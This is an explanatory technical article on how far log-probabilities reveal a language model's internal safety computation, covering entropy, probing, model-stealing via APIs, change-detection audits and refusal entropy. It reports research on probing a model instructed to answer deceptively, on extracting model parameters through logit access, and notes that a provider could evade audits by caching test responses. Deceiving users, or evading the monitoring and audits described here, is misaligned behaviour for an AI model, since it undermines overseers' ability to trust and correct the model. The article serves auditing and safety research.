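# What output log-probabilities can and cannot reveal about a model's internal safety computation

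## Log-probabilities, calibration and internal representations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots write by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the text and running the network again. Users usually don't see the probabilities, but some companies that sell access to models return their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs, along with the text. Researchers outside the company cannot inspect the model's internals, and they rarely get a more direct measurement of the model than these logprobs.

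When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, some computation has distinguished the request from a harmless one about chemistry. The text of the refusal shows only the result of that computation. Log-probabilities also show how close the alternatives were, which makes them useful to safety researchers. Dong (2025), introducing the feature for Google's Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, treated log-probabilities as a view of the computation itself, writing that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box". Whether this is right depends on where in the model the log-probabilities come from.

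### One token's passage through the model

The text enters as a row of tokens, and the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact formula for what a layer does to the vector h at one position:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term transforms what the position already holds. The running total h is the hidden state. After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a final matrix, which has one row or column for each token in the vocabulary. Out comes one raw score per token, the logit z. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

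pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model then samples one token from this distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains this in more detail. A token with probability pᵢ has log-probability ln pᵢ, which is 0 if pᵢ = 1 and negative otherwise.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials of those logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 64.7, gives the probability of each token.

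| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.844 | −0.17 | 0.980 | 0.629 |
| B | 2 | 0.114 | −2.17 | 0.018 | 0.231 |
| C | 1 | 0.042 | −3.17 | 0.002 | 0.140 |

The gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits (A is 2 higher than B in both columns). Adding 100 to every logit would change no probability, so log-probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant. This loses little information, since a complete set of log-probabilities still constrains the last hidden state tightly enough that outsiders can recover some of the last layer's structure. Much more is lost about the earlier layers, because dozens of them, at every position in the text, affect the output only through this final readout.

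Temperature is a setting, T, that divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it, as the last two columns show. Many systems also restrict the draw to the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest set that covers a given share of the probability (top-p). The returned log-probabilities may not reflect any of these adjustments. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calculates them before applying temperature and truncation, according to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on the project's forum. An interface built that way would report 0.844 for token A even if the sampler, at temperature 2, drew it with probability 0.629. Anyone comparing log-probabilities with the frequencies of sampled answers first has to check whether the log-probabilities include these adjustments.

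Token entropy condenses the whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the three tokens above, the terms are 0.14, 0.25 and 0.13, which add up to an entropy of about 0.52 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when three tokens are equally likely.

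For a whole answer s to a prompt x, probabilities multiply and so log-probabilities add:

ln p(s | x) = Σₜ ln p(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

This sum depends heavily on length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a sequence probability of only 0.12. Researchers therefore often divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

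### What a top-k list leaves out

A vocabulary can hold 150,000 tokens, but commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities do so only for the top few tokens, often 20. In Dong's example, Gemini is asked to label a restaurant review and returns "Neutral" at −0.0214, "Positive" at −4.8219 and "Negative" at −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, so the missing share, ε, is about 1%.

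An entropy calculation has to handle the missing probability ε. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, stop the sum at the twentieth token. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) assigns the missing probability to one extra "other" token, and Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, do the same. Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, rescale the returned probabilities to sum to 1. If an interface returned only tokens A and B from the table, stopping early would give 0.39 nats and rescaling would give 0.37, compared with a true entropy of 0.52. Adding an "other" token would give the correct value here because only one token is missing, but with several missing it would also underestimate the entropy.

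Meng and colleagues derive the size of the error for the rescaled version. The true entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) · H(head) + ε · H(tail)

Here the head is the returned list and the tail is every other token, each rescaled to sum to 1, and H₂(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy of the choice between them. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed ε ln|V| + H₂(ε), where |V| is the vocabulary size. With 5% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the first term alone is about 0.6 nats, more than the entire entropy of the three-token example. Meng and colleagues also warn that the error can change sign when ε is large and the tail holds one high-probability token. This cannot happen with a true top-k list, which would include that token. Dropping the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest always gives a more concentrated distribution,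 so the estimate is too low at any ε.

The worst case assumes that the tail is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives a tighter bound for systems that keep only the most likely tokens. If a system keeps 50 tokens and the top 20 hold 95% of the probability, the missing 5% can spread over only 30 tokens, so summing over just the top 20 omits at most 0.32 nats of entropy.

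How much this matters depends on the use. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed their entropies from the full vocabulary for one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, and checked how well each version separated wrong mathematical answers from right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Using the full vocabulary changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 for averages, spreads and quantiles of the entropy, so a top-20 list is probably good enough for ranking, at least on that kind of task. Comparing the entropy levels of two kinds of prompt is riskier, because ε tends to grow as the distribution flattens, which makes the shortfall largest where the entropy is highest. The list is also a poor way to study a single token, because if that token ranks twenty-first, an outsider learns only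 that its probability does not exceed the twentieth's.

### Calibration, ranking and the effect of context

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right: of the answers scored at 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts n answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

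ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a model answers 100 questions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Halving every score from a well-calibrated detector would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC, so a detector can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other.

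Both measures depend on the text in front of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models on four question-answering datasets and varied only the context in which they measured the answers' probability. The geometric-mean probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which also asked for a stated confidence. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, which rescaling the probabilities could not have done, so the context also changed how the answers ranked. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A researcher who measures log-probabilities under a different system prompt from the one users face may therefore be measuring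 something else.

A model learns to predict text in general during pretraining. Post-training then shifts its output probabilities by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, often in stock phrases. A probability of 0.99 on the first word of a refusal may therefore reflect training on a stock phrase more than certainty that the request is harmful.

### Four quantities that share the name "confidence"

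The word covers at least four quantities in this literature, and papers that seem to disagree are sometimes measuring different ones.

The interface returns probabilities for tokens, so the probability of a single meaning is split among its possible wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described how "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can score low because it has synonyms.

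*The probability of a meaning* repairs this by summing over every wording s in a class c of equivalent answers:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s in c

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference between entropy over strings and entropy over meanings with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 nats over the strings but 0.33 nats over the meanings, because the first two answers mean the same thing and together have probability 0.9. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers sample a set of answers and use a second model to group those that imply each other.

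*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence, give near-maximum values more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence can also be more accurate than the token probability. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, it put a probability of about 1.0 on "heads" every time, but in conversation it gave the correct odds. The log-probability in this case measures how predictable the model's reply is, not how likely a coin is to land heads.

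*Agreement across samples* can be measured without special access, for example by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers match in meaning. With enough samples, the share of answers with a given meaning approaches the probability of that meaning at the sampling temperature, but slowly. Ten matching answers are the most likely result when the true probability is 0.95 (they occur 60% of the time), and they are also what one would see at 0.9999. Log-probabilities can distinguish these two cases, but neither method shows whether the answer is true.

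A model's stated confidence also draws on internal information that the answer's log-probabilities don't capture. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Six measures drawn from the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence was no better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for average log-probability.

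### Decodable and causally used

The 38% in that study comes from a probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and compares it with a threshold. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a related method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state at a middle layer to show which tokens score highest at that point.

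A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention. Researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to the hidden state in mid-computation, patch it by copying in a hidden state from a run on different text, or ablate it by removing a component. If the output changes in the expected direction, and does not change under a matched control, they have evidence that the model uses the component. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied a removal test to the language model BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

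Kumaran and colleagues found that steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the model's stated confidence. A probe could still decode confidence at the next token, but steering there did not change stated confidence. Intervening at the position whose final hidden state produces the logits for the answer's first word did not change it either.

A failed probe also doesn't rule out that a component affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. In its middle layers, copying one object's hidden state from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes could barely decode the count there. In the last layers, probes on the same objects were more than 90% accurate, but copying had no effect. This was a small vision model, and language models may differ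 in the details.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test for a safety-relevant property. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined an established probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's output responded to it. The top 200 features on each list had 22 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts, so the shared features controlled the answer, but removing them did not make the model more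 honest.

Interventions can also fail. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the experimenters steered hidden states along a probe's direction, but their pre-set check on the apparatus failed, so they declared the result uninterpretable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, which seems the right default.

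Log-probabilities have one advantage over a probe, which may detect information that the model never uses. The logits are always used, because the sampler draws the token from them. Tiwari and colleagues measured behaviour as the difference between the logits for "True" and "False", which an outsider could compute from log-probabilities if both tokens were on the list. But the logits are the last step before sampling, and very different internal computations can produce the same logits.

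### Internal safety computation

Internal safety computation means the processing inside a model that represents harm, risk or deceit, or that determines whether the model refuses or answers. This definition deliberately covers both functions, though they may be separate in the model. A model could represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse because of a surface cue without representing any harm. Research on the refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space whose removal reduces refusals, is relevant to whether the two functions are separate.

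Inferring an internal safety computation from a model's output requires an extra assumption, which some papers state more openly than others. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Average token entropy was lower before passages in which a model questioned whether a request was safe (1.296) than before other passages (1.473). Kim and colleagues interpret a drop in entropy as a point where the model settles on a decision, and call entropy a "heuristic proxy" for its internal commitment. They then built a defence that inserts a safety reminder at low-entropy moments, and it made the models considerably safer. The defence can work even if their interpretation is wrong. Low entropy shows that the next token was predictable, which can happen because the model has decided to comply,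 but also because it is finishing a stock phrase.

For a refusal, a harm judgment, a falsehood or a rare dangerous output, what information do log-probabilities add to the text that anyone can sample, and what do hidden states add to log-probabilities?

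## Identifying a model and detecting changes to it

Log-probabilities are better evidence of which model is running than of what that model has computed about a request. The reason lies in the model's fixed final matrix, W, which turns the last hidden state h into the logits z:

z = W h

W has d columns, one for each number in h, where d is the model's width. Widths are usually a few thousand, far smaller than the vocabulary, so a few thousand numbers determine all the logits. The logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, whatever prompts an outsider tries.

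### Recovering the width and the last hidden state

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2, and the two columns of W are (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (1, −2, 2, −2, 1). Three prompts produce the final hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first three columns of numbers below are the log-probabilities an interface would return if it reported them for every token. Subtracting each column's mean gives the last three.

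| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 1, centred | Prompt 2, centred | Prompt 3, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.45 | −1.57 | −0.60 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.45 | −4.57 | −3.60 | 1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.45 | −0.57 | −1.00 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| D | −3.45 | −4.57 | −4.80 | −1 | −2 | −2.2 |
| E | −4.45 | −1.57 | −3.00 | −2 | 1 | −0.4 |

Centring removes the constant that softmax leaves undetermined. In every row, the centred value for prompt 3 is now 0.6 times the value for prompt 1 plus 0.8 times the value for prompt 2. Any further prompt would give another mixture of the same two columns. Five centred numbers could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the rank is two, which equals the width. In a real model, the rank equals the width if there are enough prompts and both W and the hidden states use all d dimensions. Otherwise, the rank is a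 lower bound on the width.

Someone who knew W could solve for h from a single full column, because there are more equations than unknowns. Someone who has only the outputs can't quite do this. For any invertible matrix G,

z = W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so a model with the matrix WG and the hidden states G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same logits. Doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden state, for example, changes nothing that an outsider could see. The outputs therefore fix the last hidden state up to a linear change of coordinates.

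They also omit the hidden state's original length, because the model rescales h to a standard length just before the multiplication. (All three hidden states in the example have length 1.) This rescaling makes the outputs more distinctive, because vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) checked full outputs from four open models against each model's ellipse. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude, and the method also distinguished one model's final version from its last saved checkpoint. Faking such an output without the model's parameters would require fitting the ellipse first. The computing time needed to fit it grows with the sixth power of the width, and Finlayson and colleagues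 managed it only for a model with a million parameters.

A change of coordinates only changes the weights a linear probe needs, so a probe could in principle read anything from the full log-probabilities that it can read from the last normalised hidden state. Any extra information in the hidden states has to come from earlier layers, other positions in the text, or the vector length that rescaling removes.

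Those exceptions cover most of the model. If a model represents a request as harmful in a middle layer, at the request's last word, the final hidden state before the reply needs to carry only enough information to pick the reply's first token. The recovered coordinates are also unlabelled, so finding a direction that tracks harm would still require labelled examples, and showing that the model uses that direction would require an intervention.

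A top-20 list gives only 19 independent differences, far fewer than a full vector gives, while there are thousands of unknowns. Rounding also removes some detail. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5-4B, the final multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic reduced about 256,000 gaps between logits to 223 distinct values. Repeating the multiplication at higher precision recovered the finer differences, so the hidden states still contained them.

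### Width, size and number format

Around the start of 2024, some commercial interfaces returned the top few log-probabilities and also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Customers could combine these features to reconstruct full vectors of log-probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models, and recovered the final matrix of both, up to the unknown G, for under $20 in total. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

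Carlini and colleagues estimated the widths of six open models, whose true widths are public, and five of the estimates were off by at most 1. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. They traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Working separately, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their raw estimate of the model's width was between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have inflated the estimate. Their guess is plausible, but the actual width is unpublished.

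OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block this kind of extraction or make it more expensive. Providers now cite the risk of extraction as one reason for withholding log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

NightVision, a method that Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, needs much less access. It assumes an interface that returns the log-probability of only the sampled token. They sample often enough for the same tokens to turn up under many different prompts, then use the results to build a table of numbers whose rank they can estimate. They then estimate the model's depth from response times, since the time to process a long prompt grows roughly with the number of layers, the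 width and the square of the prompt's length.

On 32 open models, the width estimates had an average error of 23%. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 50% on average. The method typically needs around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues didn't run it on a commercial model, and the timing part relies on calibration against known models.

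The format in which a model stores its logits is much easier to find. BF16, a common 16-bit format, is so coarse that neighbouring values near 1 are about 0.008 apart. Softmax hides this spacing by subtracting the same high-precision constant from every logit. In their 2026 conference paper *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gives values BF16 can represent exactly. In an example from their blog post on *precision extraction*, adding 3.1374 to −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288 gives three such values, 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, apart from rounding. Twenty values from a finer format would almost never all fit BF16 by chance.

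Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash uses 32-bit logits. They could not verify this independently, although the method worked on a small open model whose logits they had converted to known formats. The main error in that test was mistaking one 8-bit format for another, which happened in 11% of tests of that format. The result applies only to the logits, since a model may use other formats in its earlier layers. A provider could also defeat the method by adding a little noise.

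### Log-probability tracking

A model's width and number format reveal little about how it handles a dangerous request. But because log-probabilities are sensitive to the model's parameters, outsiders can also use them to notice when a provider has changed something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes a method that sends a service the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the top log-probabilities. The method does this several times on each of two occasions and tests whether the log-probabilities have changed.

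Checking whether log-probabilities are exactly equal would fail, because they vary even when the model stays the same. Computers round at each step of a calculation, so doing the same sum in a different order can change the last digits. The result can also change slightly with the other requests in a server's batch or the hardware that handles the request. Different implementations of the same operation can also give different results. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two standard implementations of attention and finds that their logits agree to within 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic, but not in BF16.

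Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log-probability as a noisy measurement and compare averages. If āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i on one occasion and āᵢ′ the average on the other, their test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|

over the n tokens that appear in any of the lists. When a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest value on that list, which is the highest it could have had. They then pool the responses from both occasions, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and calculate S for each shuffle. If few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, chance variation is an unlikely explanation.

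To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some versions were fine-tuned (trained further) for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others had random noise added to their weights or a share of their weights set to zero. The researchers compared their test with two text-based tests, using ten samples from each model for each prompt. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

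| Test | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token responses | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage is its price, which is more than 2,000 times lower. Tracking was also more sensitive to small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it could detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16. It did worse on LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. This weakness matters because providers may well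 use LoRA for modest updates.

Chauvin and colleagues also followed 189 live endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. However, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule avoids false alarms but would probably miss light fine-tuning, so OpenAI's models may still have changed.

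No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider had altered the tokeniser, which converts between text and tokens.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Sampled text can do nearly as well, given the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the method relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the first token leads the second by a gap g at temperature T, and no other token is close, its probability is

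p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Sampling at a low temperature can make a tiny change in the logits visible in the text. If two tokens' logits are exactly tied, each token has a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. If an update to the model then moves the gap between them to 0.05, the favored token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 0.512, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 0.993, so the model almost always picks that token.

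Exact ties should never happen in theory, but rounding and server noise make them common in practice. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, their method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method managed 0.61 at that price. Over 23 days they monitored 53 live endpoints and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. In January 2026, the provider began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

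Log-probabilities mainly make it cheaper to detect that a known service has changed. Using them costs roughly a sixteenth as much and doesn't require a search for special prompts.

Checking whether a provider is serving the model it advertises is harder, because the auditor has no earlier measurement to compare with. Providers often run models at lower precision to save memory and computation (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores hardly helped, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and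 its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log-probabilities, but using it requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Even with a copy, the auditor has to allow for differences in software and hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measured departures from a full-precision Llama 3 using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of cases when the model was run normally in BF16, 1.7% for an 8-bit version, and 11% for a substitute model. With enough measurements, an auditor can easily detect a gap this large, but a dishonest provider could route suspected audits to the real model.

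### What a detected change means for safety

A safety evaluation holds only for the model tested. If a provider later retrains the model, compresses it or gives it a new system prompt, a published refusal rate may no longer apply, even if the service keeps its name. Fine-tuning for one purpose can also alter a model's responses in unrelated areas. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues for stable services partly because an initial audit loses its relevance when the service changes.

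Some changes are unplanned. In 2025 the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) of xAI's Grok on the platform X changed three times, twice because of what the company described as rogue employees and once because of a bad update. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A cheap hourly test might have caught problems like these earlier if it queried the affected version. A tracker connected to xAI's developer interface might not have detected a change to a system prompt used only on X.

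An alarm doesn't show whether the model has become more or less safe. S measures how far the first-token probabilities after "x" have moved, and both a new graphics driver and training that removes refusals could move them. A larger S doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous change either. Switching to 8-bit weights can shift some logits by about one unit, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, but this doesn't necessarily change any refusals. A small, targeted update could change many refusals while barely moving the probabilities after "x".

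Full output vectors would reveal a little more about the kind of change. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) reason that if the logits change but stay in the same d-dimensional space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. A move to a different space suggests that the provider has fine-tuned the whole model. Neither pattern is evidence about safety, because harmless and harmful training can each produce either one.

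The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a provider removed a separate filter that screens dangerous requests before they reach the model, the response to "x" would stay the same. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return a stored response. Chauvin and colleagues present tracking as a trigger for fuller investigation, which seems right, because a safety researcher has to rerun the original evaluation after an alarm.

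### A claim that outputs reveal 40% of internal structure

The LessWrong post *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* argues that about 40% of the variance in a model's "internal representational structure" can be recovered from its behaviour, and that outsiders could therefore monitor a model's internals for drift. If this were true, log-probabilities could show not only that a model had changed but also what had changed inside it.

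The experiment is much narrower than that. Its author ran 100 short texts (1,539 tokens) through GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. For each token, he or she calculated three summaries of the full logits (entropy, skewness and variance) and used them to predict the first principal component of the hidden states, which is the direction along which they vary most. The best correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.65, at layer 11 of 12, and squaring that gives the 40% figure.

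That figure describes one direction out of 768, and the post doesn't report how much of the total variance lies along it. If the share were 30%, the predictions would account for about 13% of the total. Even this is generous, because it treats the square of 0.65, a rank correlation, as the share of variance explained. The features come from the full set of logits, which commercial interfaces don't return.

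The post has no baseline either, but its result for layer 0 of GPT-2 can serve as one. That layer holds only the identity and position of each token, which anyone who wrote the text already knows, and the three features still reach a correlation of 0.36 there. Some of the correlation at later layers may also arise because the same words affect both the hidden states and the outputs. For the final layer, the rank argument already shows that full logits determine nearly the whole normalised hidden state, which is a much stronger result. The 40% therefore measures only how much three summary numbers retain along one direction.

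LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong. The larger problem is that the experiment compared different texts on one unchanged model. Testing whether outputs reveal drift inside a model would require running the same texts before and after changing the model.

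## Refusals with the same entropy as ordinary answers

Token entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" 0.84, "Sure" 0.11 and "The" 0.04 as the first word of its reply to one request. For a second request, it gives "Sure" 0.84, "Sorry" 0.11 and "The" 0.04. It will probably refuse the first request and answer the second, yet both distributions have an entropy of about 0.52 nats, because swapping the labels only reorders the terms in the entropy sum.

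The two requests are easy to tell apart from their log-probabilities. "Sorry" is 2 nats above "Sure" in the first case and 2 nats below it in the second. Even a list of the top two tokens would show this, so the problem comes from summarizing the log-probabilities as entropy.

Entropy also can't show whether a model is undecided about refusing. If "Sorry" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the model refuses about half the time. If "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is still 0.69 nats, but the model is almost certain to refuse and only the wording varies.

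Sometimes even the full distribution over the first token isn't enough to tell whether the model will refuse. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I recommend", so a probability of 0.99 on "I" is consistent with either a refusal or an answer. The log-probabilities of the next word or two usually distinguish them.

Many researchers average entropy over a whole reply, which hides still more. Suppose the first token of a refusal has an entropy of 0.52 nats and is the only position where the reply could have become either a refusal or an answer. If the 19 tokens of stock phrasing after it have 0.02 nats each, the average is 0.045 nats, less than a tenth of the first token's entropy.

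Anyone can recognize a refusal by reading it, so the weakness of entropy matters when researchers use it to choose automatically which replies to check, or as evidence of how firmly a model "decided" to refuse. Some studies find that refusals have unusually low entropy, and others find that they look like ordinary answers. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared refusals with and which kind of refusal they measured. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request that it might be able to fulfil, while in a knowledge refusal it declines a question because it lacks the answer.

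### Safety refusals and harmful answers

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied safety refusals by running 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on four instruction-tuned models. They sorted the responses into safe and harmful ones and averaged the token entropy of each response. The last column gives the gap between the safe and harmful responses in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

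| Model | Entropy of safe responses | Entropy of harmful responses | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

The two groups do differ in entropy, but they overlap a good deal. If the entropies were normally distributed with equal spread, these effect sizes would correspond to AUROCs between about 0.66 and 0.76. Each model would also need its own threshold, since safe responses from the smaller Qwen model have nearly as much entropy as harmful ones from the larger.

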